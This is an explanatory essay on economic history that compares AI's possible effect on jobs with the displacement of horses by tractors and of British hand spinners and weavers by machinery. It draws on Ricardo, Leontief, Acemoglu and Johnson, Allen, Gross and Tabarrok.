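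The optimist would have been wrong within about a year in Britain, but would have looked right for another 18 years on American farms, where the reassurances continued almost until horse numbers peaked. In 1915 a tractor maker told farmers in a sales booklet that they would always need some horses for light jobs. The same year, a farm magazine promised that tractors would keep horses in better condition and spirits by taking over the heavy work.

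The history of horses is a strong argument against dismissing the next alarm about automation just because earlier ones were wrong. It is weaker evidence that the next alarm will prove right. Leontief and later writers chose horses because demand for their work collapsed, and a single case chosen for that reason can show that such a collapse is possible but not how likely it is.

A forecaster in 1900 could have done better by asking why earlier alarms about horses had proved wrong. Horses had survived the railways largely because trains could not leave their tracks, so the forecaster needed to watch for an engine that could travel on ordinary roads and across fields. A forecaster today can similarly ask what work kept people employed through earlier waves of machines, and whether AI can now do it.

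Leontief's own forecast got the timing wrong. In 1982 he saw what he called a "chronic increase in unemployment" from one business cycle to the next, and the American unemployment rate was above 10 percent from that September until the following June. But Conversable Economist points out that the rate later fell to 5.5 percent or lower in several periods. Like Clague in the 1930s and the Ad Hoc Committee in 1964, Leontief had mistaken a slump for a trend. His broader claim that the role of labor is "bound to diminish" survived because it had no date, but that is also a weakness, since no number of good years could refute it.

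### How people differ from horses

Porter wrote in 2016 that most economists still rejected Leontief's comparison, though they were becoming less sure. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, recalled that when he was a student in the 1970s, economists thought only "stupid people" worried about technological unemployment. By 2015 he considered it a serious concern, noting that the share of American men aged 25 to 54 who were out of work had risen from one in 20 in the 1960s to three in 20. That rise could have many causes besides machines, so it supports his worry only weakly.

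A common objection is that people are much more versatile than horses. Horses can pull and carry, while people can retrain for all kinds of jobs. Commonweal answers that the comparison depends only on machine learning being as disruptive as the engine was, not on people being like horses. But how disruptive a machine is depends partly on what it replaces. An engine had to do two or three jobs to replace the horse, while AI would have to do thousands to replace people, including the jobs they might move into. Versatility makes people much harder to displace than horses were, though it would offer little protection against a machine that was just as versatile and cheaper.

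Brynjolfsson and McAfee think that people differ from horses in four other ways:

- People want some services from other people, such as coaching, therapy, and the hospitality of a favorite bar.
- They can own capital and live on the income from it.
- They can vote.
- They can revolt.

Only the demand for human company keeps people in work without help from politics. Brynjolfsson and McAfee consider it the strongest reason that human labor will not disappear soon, but they also see a real possibility that this demand will not provide enough jobs in the long run. People still want horses for racing and riding, but these employ far fewer horses than farming did.

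Voters can protect jobs too, for example through laws that require a person to do the work, as with radiologists. They can also protect incomes when jobs disappear. Brynjolfsson and McAfee's example is Alaska, which pays its residents a yearly dividend from its oil revenues. In 2014 each resident received $1,884, which is far too little to live on. Most people currently get little help from owning capital, since the poorer half of the population typically owns about 5 percent of all wealth.

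Brynjolfsson and McAfee write that Leontief missed important differences between people and horses. This is only partly fair, because he discussed one of them, the vote, in both 1979 and 1983. He joked that horses with the vote could have had Congress put 20 million of them out to pasture and charge it to the military budget. He wanted people to use their votes to get shorter working hours and income outside the labor market. His prediction was about the demand for labor, and he thought politics could keep people from sharing the horse's fate even if it came true.

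Leontief also considered income from capital. The Iowa farm family in his 1982 essay had once worked 75 or 80 hours a week with its horses. Fifty years later it worked much less and lived much better, because the income from its machinery more than made up for any fall in what its labor earned. Leontief called the change "smooth and practically painless". But that family owned its farm and kept it. Conversable Economist points out that farming's share of American workers fell from 25 to 30 percent down to 2 or 3 percent over the same half-century, so about nine in ten of the family's neighbors had to find another way to make a living.

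## The view that the hand-loom weavers are the closer precedent

Unlike Leontief's farm family, Britain's hand-loom weavers did not own the machines that took over their work. Acemoglu and Johnson, two MIT economists, think the weavers are the closer precedent for AI. In this view, a large group of workers can lose most of its income for a generation while the industry around it booms, even though the economy does not run out of work.

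Acemoglu and Johnson argue against what they call the "productivity bandwagon", the belief that higher productivity eventually raises everyone's pay. They think this happens only if machines create new tasks for people, or if cheaper products lead to enough hiring elsewhere. Workers also need enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. They argue that these conditions were mostly missing in British cotton until at least the 1830s.

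Cotton is a hard case for optimists because pay fell even though demand grew fast. The industry's share of British output rose from about 1 percent in the early 1780s to 7 or 8 percent in 1811–13, but cotton workers' average weekly pay fell from 200 pence in 1806 to 108 pence in 1820.

### Ricardo's change of mind

In 1819 Ricardo was still telling the House of Commons that "machinery did not lessen the demand for labour". He retracted this in a chapter he added to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1821). He explained that he had wrongly assumed that whenever the income of landlords and capitalists rose, the country's total output rose too.

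In his example, a capitalist has £7,000 in buildings and tools and spends £13,000 a year on wages. Each year the workers produce goods worth £15,000, which replaces the wages and leaves a profit of £2,000. One year the capitalist has half the workers build a machine, so the other half produce only £7,500 of goods. The machine is also worth £7,500, so the capitalist is as rich as before. But after spending the usual £2,000 of profit, the capitalist has only £5,500 left for wages, 58 percent less than before. If the machine and the remaining workers keep the profit at £2,000, the capitalist has no reason to mind that output has halved.

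Ricardo concluded that workers' fear of machinery "is not founded on prejudice and error". But he pointed out that his example assumed the machine arrived suddenly, whereas real machines spread gradually and owners mostly pay for them out of new savings. He also opposed discouraging machinery, because he thought owners would then move their capital abroad and it would employ nobody in Britain.

In one case in the chapter, a farmer with a hundred men finds it more profitable to replace fifty of them with horses and feed the horses the men's food. Senior (1830), in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages*, replied that machinery could lower general wages only if the people building it would otherwise have made goods for workers, or if the machine itself consumed more of those goods than it produced. The second condition can apply to horses, which eat, but not to looms.

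Acemoglu and Johnson think that the weavers' distress probably changed Ricardo's mind about machines. He entered Parliament in 1819 and sat on a committee on poor relief. That August, the authorities used force to break up a rally for political reform in Manchester, where weavers' anger over pay was part of the unrest. Ricardo had rejected a similar argument about machines that another economist, John Barton, put to him in 1817, so events may well have been what later persuaded him. But nobody has found direct evidence of this, and Ricardo's chapter on machinery does not mention the weavers. The chapter also describes an employer tying up the wage fund in a machine, which differs from what happened to them.

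### The boom in hand weaving

Spinning machines at first helped the hand-loom weavers. In the early 1700s it took more than 50,000 hours to spin 100 pounds of cotton into yarn. Samuel Crompton's spinning mule cut this to about 2,000 hours in 1780, and by about 1795 powered mules needed 300. Yarn became cheap and plentiful, but people still had to weave it by hand.

Bythell (1969) notes in *The Handloom Weavers* that cotton hand weavers did not exist as a distinct group before the 1770s. Until then, spinners had struggled to make cotton yarn strong enough for the lengthwise threads of a cloth, so weavers had mostly combined it with linen. An 1828 account in Fordham University's *Modern History Sourcebook* describes families turning storerooms, cart-houses and old barns into loom shops. A Bolton manufacturer whom Bythell quotes recalled weavers who delivered their work in top boots and ruffled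 shirts and called theirs "the trade of a gentleman".

High pay drew many people into hand-loom weaving. According to William Cunningham's history *The Industrial Revolution*, so many farm laborers took up weaving that farmers had to raise wages to keep enough workers. A loom cost little, the work was easy to learn, and people could do it at home. The number of cotton hand weavers rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 240,000 in 1820.

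The figures below, which Acemoglu and Johnson take from earlier historians, show what happened next. Pay is in old pence (240 to the pound).

| Date | Hand-loom weavers' weekly pay | Hand-loom weavers | Power looms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 240 pence | 184,000 | Few |
| 1820 | 99 pence | 240,000 | 14,150 |
| Early 1830s | 75 pence (1830) | 200,000 to 250,000 | About 100,000 (1833) |

A parliamentary committee worked out in 1835 how much flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's weekly income would buy. The average fell from 281 pounds around 1800 to 103 pounds in 1818–25.

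The pay figures are rough because employers paid weavers by the piece, and output varied so much that Bythell warns against inferring earnings from piece rates. Weavers also worked longer as rates fell. In the good years some reportedly worked four days a week, and by the 1830s many worked 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week, so pay per hour probably fell even more than pay per week. But a government investigator in the 1830s complained that weavers hid their other income because they wanted Parliament to help them. Still, Bythell reports that historians who agree on little else about the industrial revolution all accept that the weavers became poorer.

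### Pay fell before the power looms spread

The hand-loom weavers' weekly pay fell by 165 pence between 1806 and 1830, and 141 pence of that fall came before 1820, when power looms were still a small part of the industry. These dates don't fit well with the usual account that the power loom impoverished the weavers.

In 1820 a power loom wove about as fast as a good hand weaver, but a mill ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day, so it might produce one and a half to nearly two times as much cloth in a week. By this rough calculation, all 14,150 power looms did the work of perhaps 21,000 to 25,000 hand weavers, about a tenth of the trade. The 2,400 power looms of 1813 did the work of about 2 percent. Yet Cunningham found that cotton weavers' earnings had already fallen by about half between 1800 and 1808, and he wrote that this early distress "cannot be assigned to the introduction of machinery".

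Overcrowding is a better explanation for the first fall. The number of weavers kept growing after 1806 even as pay collapsed, and people competing for the same work had to accept lower rates. Demand for British cloth was also weak in parts of Europe. Cunningham explains that Britain was exporting cheap machine-made yarn, which German manufacturers wove themselves.

The end of the Napoleonic Wars in 1815 may have contributed to the later fall in weavers' pay, though it can't explain why pay had already halved by 1808. Ricardo pointed out that when a war ends, discharged soldiers and sailors compete for other work and push down wages. Slumps also reduced weavers' earnings. The Open University's *‘Alas Poor Weavers’* describes a deep depression in the cotton trade in 1826. In the Lancashire district of Colne, a weaving family of six could earn about 19 shillings a week in 1825 and less than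 12 in 1826.

Machines still played a large part. Spinning machines created the boom that drew so many people into weaving. Pay in an overcrowded trade usually recovers once demand catches up or enough people leave. Demand for cotton cloth did grow enormously, but after 1820 most of the new work went to the mills. By 1833 there were at least 100,000 power looms, and they ran faster. By the same rough method, they could do the work of 180,000 to 270,000 hand weavers, which was about the size of the whole trade. Power looms are therefore a much better explanation for why the weavers' pay never recovered than for why it fell.

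The timing of the collapse in weavers' earnings is disputed. Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, calculates that good weavers earned more than building laborers until about 1817, and puts the collapse mainly in the 1820s. If he is right, the collapse came closer to the spread of the power loom, and the machine caused more of it. His figures are for skilled men working full time on particular cloths, while the 240 and 99 pence are averages for the whole trade, so both sets of figures could be accurate.

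### Why inventors built the power loom

Allen argues that high pay led to the weavers' downfall, because it made even a bad power loom worth using. He begins with what a weaver could earn:

weekly income = (price of a piece of cloth − yarn − manufacturer's costs) × pieces woven per week

A standard 29-yard piece of cloth sold for an average of 279 pence in 1800–14. The yarn cost about 189 pence, which left 90 for the weaver and the manufacturer. Because yarn made up so much of the price, a small fall in the price of cloth could mean a large fall in pay. A good weaver made about two pieces a week, so if the price fell by 30 pence, or 11 percent, and other costs stayed the same, the weaver would lose about 60 pence a week.

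Allen then asks how fast a power loom had to run before a mill owner would want one. He uses costs that the economic historian John Lyons reconstructed for a mill with 100 looms. The owner's rate of return, r, is the rate that solves

K = Σ (pq − C) / (1 + r)^t, summed over the years t = 1 to 10

where K is the cost of the mill, p the price of a piece of cloth, q the number of pieces it makes in a year and C its yearly running costs. Owners wanted a return of about 10 to 15 percent. The mill cost about £4,500, so a 15 percent return required about £900 a year after running costs.

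The results depend on how many times a minute the shuttle crossed the loom, allowing for stoppages. A good hand weaver averaged 65 crossings. The improved power loom that William Horrocks patented in 1803 averaged only 35. It could still compete because mills ran it for longer hours and paid women less than hand weavers earned. The dressing machine stiffened the yarn in advance so that one weaver could tend two looms.

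- At the actual price of cloth, a mill with a dressing machine would have returned 15 percent at 38 crossings a minute, close to the speed at which Horrocks's loom entered use.
- If weavers had earned only as much as building laborers, cloth would have sold for about 249 pence. The loom would then have needed about 64 crossings, which power looms did not reach until around 1820.

A cautious reading is that weavers' high pay during their golden age brought commercial power weaving forward by perhaps twenty years. Allen goes too far in concluding that without the golden age, the power loom might never have existed. Edmund Cartwright spent about £30,000 trying to build one, starting in the 1780s, when weavers often earned little more than laborers. His looms failed commercially, which fits the model, but his efforts show that inventors did not need high weaving wages to try.

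By the 1840s, power looms had displaced most cotton hand weavers in Britain. The looms needed only small changes to weave linen, but Ulster's linen manufacturers still relied on hand weavers, who cost about a shilling (12 pence) a day. The Irish famine of the 1840s then killed or drove abroad so many people that wages rose, and in the 1850s the mills began to install power looms. An 1862 book on the linen trade gave the same explanation.

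The comparison is persuasive, but power looms also became faster as wages changed. By Allen's own figures, the shuttle on a British power loom crossed about 100 times a minute in 1836, 130 in 1842 and 200 in 1860, so some Ulster manufacturers might have switched to power looms even at the old wages.

Low pay also slowed the power loom's spread in Britain. According to an 1839 report quoted by Cunningham, many fabrics were still woven by hand only because of the "exceedingly low rate of wages". Weavers could keep their work for a while by accepting less pay, like Leontief's horses on reduced oats, but the looms went on improving. Besides their price advantage, factories could promise a delivery date, whereas an employer of cottage weavers might not know within two or three weeks when the cloth would come back, according to another passage in Cunningham.

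### Why the weavers stayed

By 1820 cotton factory workers averaged 124 pence a week, 25 pence more than hand weavers, yet the number of hand weavers began to fall only after 1831. The historian David Landes attributed this partly to the weavers' "obstinacy and tenacity" in refusing to trade independence for factory discipline.

Thompson (1963) was more sympathetic. In *The Making of the English Working Class*, he wanted to rescue the "obsolete" weaver from "the enormous condescension of posterity". Acemoglu and Johnson quote his description of weaving families who worked together, talking and singing, and chose when to eat, whereas a man who entered a mill became a servant, or a "hand".

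Acemoglu and Johnson accept that this mattered but put more weight on the lack of other jobs. In 1820 the cotton factories employed 126,000 people, about half the number of hand weavers, and only 11,000 of those factory workers were weaving. The mills also preferred women and children, whom they could pay less and control more easily. No industry outside cotton was booming. Older weavers had even fewer choices. An official report of 1840, quoted in Cunningham, described men with failing sight and barely enough strength to throw the shuttle, whose grown children had left home.

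Pay in other trades supports this explanation. In Lancashire around 1770, weavers, farm laborers and building laborers earned similar amounts. By the mid-nineteenth century, Allen finds, building laborers earned three to four times as much as hand weavers. People might give up a fifth of their pay for independence, but few would willingly give up more than two-thirds of it. By then only about 40,000 hand weavers remained, probably those who found it hardest to leave.

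Bootmakers later in the century fared much better. According to the abstract of a study in Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026), mechanization eliminated 152,000 craft jobs in English bootmaking and created 144,000 new ones. Those already in the trade rarely lost their jobs, because most of the decline came from young men no longer entering it. The number of farm horses fell in much the same way. The number of weavers, by contrast, rose by almost a third between 1806 and 1820, when it needed to fall.

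### Bargaining power and pay in the rest of Britain

Acemoglu and Johnson also blame politics. Before 1832 fewer than 10 percent of British men could vote, and for much of the period the law banned workers from bargaining together. Factory owners, by contrast, reportedly agreed not to hire anyone who had quit a neighboring mill.

In 1808 weavers asked Parliament for a legal minimum rate of pay, but Parliament refused. According to Cunningham, a witness told an inquiry that the leading manufacturers of Bolton generally favored the minimum. They may have wanted it because it would have stopped rivals from undercutting them.

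A minimum wage might not have saved the trade. In Allen's model, high pay for hand weavers makes a slow power loom profitable, so a minimum near the 1806 rates would have given owners more reason to build mills. It would also have attracted more people to an overcrowded trade. Legalizing unions didn't rescue the weavers. Parliament lifted the ban on unions in 1824, though it added new restrictions a year later, and the weekly earnings of weaving families near Colne fell from 19 shillings in 1825 to 12 in 1833. Political power could have helped the weavers more by winning them support from outside the trade, such as pensions for the old or help with moving.

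The bargaining argument works better for factory workers, because owners needed them to run the machines. The workers' productivity rose quickly, but the buying power of their wages fell by about 10 percent between 1806 and 1820, then hardly grew until about 1850. Unions might have won them a larger share of the gain, but part of it had already gone to customers, many of them abroad, as cheaper cloth. By 1814–16 cotton goods made up 42 percent of British exports.

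Workers outside cotton did not gain much either. Coal miners in several districts earned about the same daily wage in 1822 as in 1800. Economic historians broadly agree that average real wages in Britain stagnated until 1815, but they disagree about the years after that:

| Historian | Rise in average real wages, 1815–51 |
|---|---|
| Charles Feinstein | 21 percent |
| Robert Allen | 25 percent |
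| Gregory Clark | 51 percent |

Allen and Clark largely agree about what workers earned in money, but they disagree about the cost of living, especially how much bread cost and how much of it families bought. Acemoglu and Johnson prefer Allen's price index, partly because Clark estimated bread prices from wheat prices even though records of actual bread prices survive. On Allen's figures, real wages did not clearly start rising until the 1830s.

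Machines can't have caused all of this stagnation. War and bad harvests raised the price of food, and the population was growing faster than ever before. Cotton was also the only industry in which factory machines had displaced large numbers of craft workers by then. Flat wages in other industries matter mainly because they show that weavers had few better-paid jobs to move to. That changed when railways and heavy industry created new tasks such as machine repair, design and clerical work. Acemoglu and Johnson think these tasks became widespread only after about 1850, by which time someone who had started weaving in 1800 would have been old or dead.

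Acemoglu and Johnson see a similar choice with AI. Developers could build systems that give workers better information for solving problems, or systems that mainly replace and monitor them. Monitoring especially worries them because it can weaken workers' bargaining power even when they keep their jobs. They are right that companies and governments can influence what gets built, but the history of Ulster linen suggests that the relative cost of people and machines limits those choices. A company that keeps expensive workers for tasks a machine can do may lose its customers.

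### The women who spun by hand

Before the spinning machines created work for weavers, they put many hand spinners, a much larger group, out of work. Around 1770, about 700,000 people in Britain, nearly all women and some children, spun wool, flax or cotton by hand. Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, estimates that they made up 8 percent of the population.

Some historians have thought that displaced spinners soon found other work. J. L. and Barbara Hammond wrote in 1919 that growing trade quickly took in anyone whom spinning machines displaced, and that weaving offered jobs to the rest. Acemoglu and Johnson quote them to explain why Ricardo was at first so relaxed about machines. Cunningham provides some local evidence for this view, noting that complaints about machine spinning soon died down in Kendal, in the northwest.

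But weaving and the cotton mills could not have absorbed them all. In 1820 there were 240,000 cotton hand weavers and 126,000 cotton factory workers. Even if former spinners had taken every one of those jobs, which they did not, little more than half of the 700,000 would have had work. Humphries and Schneider (2018), in *Stranded spinsters*, also point out that women had spun at home all over the country, while the early mills clustered around rivers in a few districts. A farm laborer's wife in Suffolk could not easily move to Lancashire without her husband, and the mills had few jobs for men. Cunningham, despite his evidence from Kendal, called the decline of spinning a "more widely diffused and serious evil" than the weavers' distress.

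No national unemployment figures exist for the period, so Schneider uses local reports. The writer Arthur Young toured England in about 1770 and found work for women widely available, with spinning in more than half of the places he described. In the early 1830s a royal commission on poor relief asked parishes about women's work. Of the 1,563 that replied, 34 percent reported little or irregular work and 14 percent reported none. Of the places that appear in both surveys, more than 40 percent had spinning in Young's time and none did by the 1830s.

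This is good evidence that women lost work, but weaker evidence that machines caused all of the loss. Humphries and Schneider acknowledge that grain farms were also hiring fewer people. In 1797, more than twenty years after the first spinning machines, another survey found only a handful of places where work was scarce or seasonal. But several parishes in the 1830s named the loss of spinning as a problem without being asked.

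Spinners' pay and employment fell together, which suggests that employers needed fewer spinners. In the eastern counties, pay dropped to 4 pence a day, from 7 or 8 pence forty years earlier, according to Cunningham. Other historians have suggested that women left paid work by choice, to spend more time on their homes, but then employers should have had to pay more to keep the remaining spinners.

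Allen agrees that factory spinning caused "large scale technological unemployment for the first time". He argues that the machines appeared because spinners had become expensive, as weavers later did, but Humphries and Schneider (2019), in *Spinning the industrial revolution*, find no evidence of high wages in spinning. They think machines appealed to employers partly because the pace and quality of work in thousands of cottages were hard to supervise. If they are right, low pay protects workers less from automation than the history of Ulster's weavers suggests.

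The spinners also cast doubt on the claim that total work survived. Acemoglu and Johnson write that Britain had no mass unemployment in this period, while Schneider calls the loss of hand spinning the largest case of technological unemployment yet examined. They disagree partly because they count different people. Most spinners combined several kinds of work and had no formal occupation, and when hand spinning disappeared, many came to depend on a husband's wages or on parish relief. A modern unemployment rate would have missed many of them too, because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work and counts anyone who works even a few hours as employed.

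## How much of the work the machine could do: evidence from tractors

Spinning machines created work for weavers, and railways created work for horses at the stations, because each machine did one job and left the next to people or horses. The three views of what this history implies for AI differ first over what happens when machines take over those remaining jobs too. The farm tractor is a good test because it first replaced horses in only a few tasks, but within about 25 years could replace them in nearly all farm work.

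### Why corn farmers kept their horses

A tractor pulls and powers farm implements, such as plows and harvesters. Steam tractors appeared around 1870, but they were heavy, expensive and prone to exploding. The first commercial success was Ford's Fordson of 1917, which was small and cheap and could pull the plows and harrows that farmers already owned. By the early 1920s it made up three-quarters of American tractor sales.

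Farmers plant corn and cotton in rows and have to weed and loosen the soil between the rows while the crop is growing. The Fordson tractor sat too low to do this. *Scale Versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2017) cites a 1922 study which found that tractors of this type could do 77 percent of field operations for common grains but only 38 percent for row crops.

A corn farmer with a tractor could not simply replace 38 percent of the horses. According to the 1922 study, the remaining jobs still took four to six horses, and five or six could run the whole farm without a tractor. A tractor would therefore have saved the farmer two horses at most, and perhaps none. That year, only about 6 percent of farms in six Corn Belt states had a tractor.

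The number of horses a farm needs depends on the biggest job that still requires them, because the same horses do different jobs at different times of year. Suppose plowing takes six horses, cultivating five and hauling two. A machine that can only plow replaces one horse. If it can also cultivate, it replaces four, and if it can haul as well, it replaces all six.

Many human workplaces are different. If ten clerks do the same mix of tasks all year and a machine takes over half of the work, the employer can keep five of them. But cotton farming in the American South followed the corn pattern, with people in place of horses. Planters needed many workers to pick the crop, which no practical machine could do, and they used yearly contracts to secure those workers. The economic historian Warren Whatley, whose argument Gross summarizes, thinks this left planters little reason to buy tractors for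 the rest of the year's work. In Texas and Oklahoma, where migrants did the picking, farmers mechanized the tasks that came before the harvest even though no one had yet built a practical cotton-picking machine. A task that machines can't do therefore protects workers much better when the employer can't hire people for that task alone.

### From wheat counties to corn counties

International Harvester was working on a tractor for row crops by 1919. In 1921 its executives voted to stop paying for the project, and it survived only because the firm's president had set aside special funds. The resulting tractor, the Farmall, went into commercial production in 1925. It was the first general-purpose tractor, meaning one that could plow, cultivate between growing rows, haul and power other implements. It stood high enough to clear growing plants, its wheels adjusted to different widths, and a motor-driven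 shaft powered the implements behind it. Rubber tires, which arrived in 1932, made tractors much better at hauling.

If the Fordson's design had kept tractors off corn farms, they should have spread first in wheat counties and later, after the Farmall, in corn counties. Gross tested this with census data on 1,033 counties in twelve midwestern states. He compared changes within each county, which removes the effect of any permanent differences between counties. For two census years, his basic equation comes down to

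change in tractor share = a + b × wheat share + c × corn share

The tractor share is the percentage of farms with a tractor, and the crop shares are percentages of the county's farmland in 1925. Between 1925 and 1930, the coefficient on wheat (b) was about 0.4 and the coefficient on corn (c) was about zero. The tractor share therefore rose about 12 percentage points more in a county with 30 percent of its land in wheat than in a county with no wheat, while extra corn made almost no difference. The pattern reversed between 1930 and 1940, and over the whole period the two crops were associated with about equal gains.

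Wheat and corn counties differed in other ways, but the reversal remained when Gross also controlled for farm size, spending on labor, mortgage debt, distance from dealers and federal farm aid. The main rival explanation is that many Corn Belt farmers could not finance a tractor until the New Deal, as the historian Sally Clarke has argued. But by 1930 about 80 percent of midwestern farms had a car and only 25 percent had a tractor, and farmers in the Dakotas were among the first to buy tractors even though foreclosures there were very common.

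The tractors' ages are the most direct evidence. The 1940 census asked when each farm's newest tractor was built. Farms with tractors were much more likely to have one from before 1930 if they were in wheat counties, and one from after 1935 if they were in corn counties.

General-purpose models made up 38 percent of tractor sales in 1935 and 85 percent in 1940, according to Olmstead and Rhode. Gross dates the change earlier. He counted serial numbers from the four main manufacturers and found that general-purpose models made up over 85 percent of production for 1933–40 as a whole. Both counts show these models dominating the market by 1940, though they cover different sets of tractors.

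Gross estimates that if tractors had spread as fast in corn counties as in wheat counties, about 32 percent of midwestern farms would have had one in 1930, instead of 26 percent. By 1940 the faster spread would have made little difference. The limits of the early design thus slowed the replacement of horses on corn farms for roughly a decade.

He also offers a reason why machines often start out narrow. A specialized design costs less to develop than a general one, and its maker can target users who already own suitable equipment. With a general design, some of the benefit goes to other firms that make implements for it. If he is right, a machine's early narrowness is weak evidence that it will stay narrow.

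### Three explanations for the slow switch

Most farms still used horses long after the Farmall appeared. In 1940, 53 percent of American farms had horses or mules and no tractor, and fewer than 5 percent had a tractor and no draft animals. These percentages, calculated from Olmstead and Rhode's figures, show that even farmers who bought tractors usually kept some horses at first.

| Year | Share of tractor-owning farms that also had horses or mules |
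|---|---|
| 1940 | 81 percent |
| 1945 | 72 percent |
| 1950 | 51 percent |
| 1954 | 35 percent |

Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, argue that farmers were not slow to adopt tractors. In their model, farmers can rent whatever they need and always choose the most profitable mix of tractors, horses and labor. The average tractor's real price did not fall much after 1920, but its quality more than doubled by 1955. Horses also took more labor to work and look after than tractors did. This extra labor cost farmers little in the early 1930s, when farm wages fell by half, but much more after wages doubled in the 1940s. The model predicts about 30 percent too few tractors in the late 1950s if wages are held at their 1910 level, and it also predicts far too few if tractor quality is held at its 1910 level.

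Olmstead and Rhode treat the horse as long-lived capital. A farmer with a healthy horse may as well keep using it, so whether farmers breed replacements is a better sign of what they expect. Olmstead and Rhode compare the price of a grown horse with the cost of raising a colt, and call this ratio "Dobbin's q", after a similar measure in finance. When the ratio is below one, breeding loses money. They find that a lasting 10 percent fall in the ratio reduced the number of colts, relative to all horses, by about 7 to 9 percent.

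The number of horses still at work understated how fast farmers were switching to tractors. Animals still supplied about 60 percent of the power on farms in 1930, but by the mid-1920s horses made up only 15 to 30 percent of the new power that farmers were investing in. Breeders reacted quickly, and in 1931 the Department of Agriculture reported that they were raising only half the colts needed to keep horse numbers steady.

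These explanations are mostly answers to different questions. Gross explains where tractors spread first, Manuelli and Seshadri explain the national total, and Olmstead and Rhode explain why so many horses stayed on farms after investment had moved to tractors. Some of Gross's evidence also fits the wage explanation. In the 1940s tractors spread fastest in counties that grew little wheat or corn, and he thinks wartime labor shortages were a likely cause.

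Manuelli and Seshadri treat tractor quality as a single number that rose over time and was the same for every farm. Gross objects that before general-purpose models arrived, tractors could not replace the horses on corn farms at any price. The county data support him, since wheat counties adopted tractors first, and a national rise in quality or wages would not by itself explain that.

The other conflict is about the price of horses. Olmstead and Rhode argue that tractors slowed their own spread by making horses and feed cheaper. In real terms, a horse was worth less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915. Manuelli and Seshadri find that fixing horse prices at their 1910 level hardly changes their results, because the purchase price was a small part of the cost of using a horse. But they do not fix the price of feed, the main expense, in that experiment, so they answer only part of Olmstead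 and Rhode's argument.

Horses also lost value in places that tractors had barely reached. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3 percent of farms had a tractor in 1925, yet horse prices had halved since 1920. Horses that northern farms and cities no longer needed were sold in the same national market. Tractor dealers in California took horses in trade and shipped them to the South. Similarly, workers in a region or occupation without machines could lose pay if displaced workers moved into it.

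### How far versatility protects

Horton, in *AI, Labor, and the Parable of the Horse*, accepts that engines made horses worth less than their feed, but he attributes this to extreme specialization rather than low skill. The only work horses did was exerting force. He argues that among people, being able to do only one thing is more typical of highly skilled workers.

His examples are truck drivers and accountants. In the pay data he uses, drivers of light trucks earned about $16 an hour, and several large occupations with similar pay, such as construction laborer, required little training. Displaced drivers would also spread across many occupations, so they would not push down pay much in any one. Accountants earned about $36 an hour, and most other jobs at that pay, such as nursing or software development, would require a lot of retraining.

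This argument works well for a machine that displaces one occupation at a time, but less well if the same machine can also do the jobs that displaced workers would move to. Drivers would then compete for those jobs with machines and with everyone else the machines had displaced. The hand-loom weavers' work was easy to learn, as Horton recommends, but they still had few better-paid jobs to go to.

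Horses were also more versatile than Horton allows. All their work was pulling and carrying, but on a corn farm in 1922 they could do a much wider range of jobs than a tractor could, which is why farmers kept them. In *what about the horses*, an online discussion of the same comparison, readers add that horses can repair themselves, find their own fuel, produce more horses and largely steer themselves. Despite these advantages, once tractors could do the main jobs on the farm, they replaced most of the horses.

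People are more versatile than the machine. How well that protects their jobs depends on which tasks the machine still can't do and how many people those tasks employ. A thousand small tasks that each need an hour of human work a week would support fewer jobs than one large task like picking cotton.

People also differ from one another, which makes a group of them more versatile than any one member. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, illustrate this with coders who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers with the opposite scores. They measure the competence of a worker or team by the harmonic mean of the two average skills:

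competence = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

A coder or writer working alone has a competence of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 in both skills, so its competence is 5. An AI system that scored 3 in both skills would beat each person individually but lose to the team. Adding more copies of the system would not raise its competence, because all the copies have the same weaknesses.

The harmonic mean penalizes weak spots heavily, so the model favors mixed teams by design. It still gives a good reason not to judge a machine only against one average worker. But the team's advantage disappears if AI becomes as good as the best coder and the best writer. Imas and colleagues also note that developers can copy AI expertise for the cost of computing, which removes the extra pay people earn when their skills are scarce.

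### Whether the machine has to be a perfect substitute

Tabarrok (2025) argues in *What About The Horses?* that horses and engines were close to perfect substitutes, but that people and AI will not be. In his example, an AI system could replace 1,000 software engineers but only two economists. The system would be better than people at both jobs, but it would still be an imperfect substitute because the number of workers it could replace would differ between them.

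He is probably right about AI, but the tractor evidence contradicts what he says about horses. A machine that could do 77 percent of the operations on one crop and 38 percent on another was not equally good at everything. Manuelli and Seshadri measure how closely tractors and horses could replace each other with the elasticity of substitution, σ, in the relation

tractor work / horse work = k × (cost of horse work / cost of tractor work)^σ

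where k is a constant. For perfect substitutes σ is infinite, and they estimate it at 5.46. Suppose farmers use equal amounts of the two at equal cost, and then the cost of tractor work falls by half. At σ = 5.46, they end up using about 44 times as much tractor work as horse work, so the horses' share drops from 50 percent to about 2 percent. At σ = 2, slightly above the figure Tabarrok gives for high-skilled and low-skilled workers, it drops only to 20 percent.

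The estimate is a national average, and tractors could do much more of the work on some farms than on others, so the exact number deserves little weight. But horses could clearly lose almost all their work even if engines were not perfect substitutes.

Tabarrok expects specialization to help people if AI is better at some kinds of work than others. If AI is much better at engineering than at economics, for example, people can do the economics and free the AI for engineering. This works well when the number of machines is limited. A reader in *what about the horses* objects that raising a new worker takes about twenty years, while starting another AI worker takes about twenty minutes. An employer who can cheaply add another copy of the AI doesn't need to free the existing copies for other work.

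Suppose a person does h units of a task in a day, a machine does m units, and the machine costs c a day. An employer who can get as many machines as needed will pay the person at most

c × h / m

If Tabarrok's uneven machine costs $100 a day, a person can earn up to $50 a day as an economist and 10 cents as an engineer. The person should choose economics, but if the machine's cost fell to $10 a day, the most they could earn would fall to $5. Relative strengths still determine which job a person should do, but the machine's cost limits what they can earn from it. That limit could stay high for a long time if scarce computing power keeps the machine expensive.

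The limit does not apply to a task that the machine can't do at all, because m is then zero. Tractors couldn't cultivate corn until the mid-1920s, for example. For people, much therefore depends on whether any large tasks will remain that AI can't do, or that customers won't accept from it. Tabarrok himself would worry if robotics advanced quickly while AI's reasoning stalled, because machines would then be closer to perfect substitutes for people.

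### Whether using tools protects people

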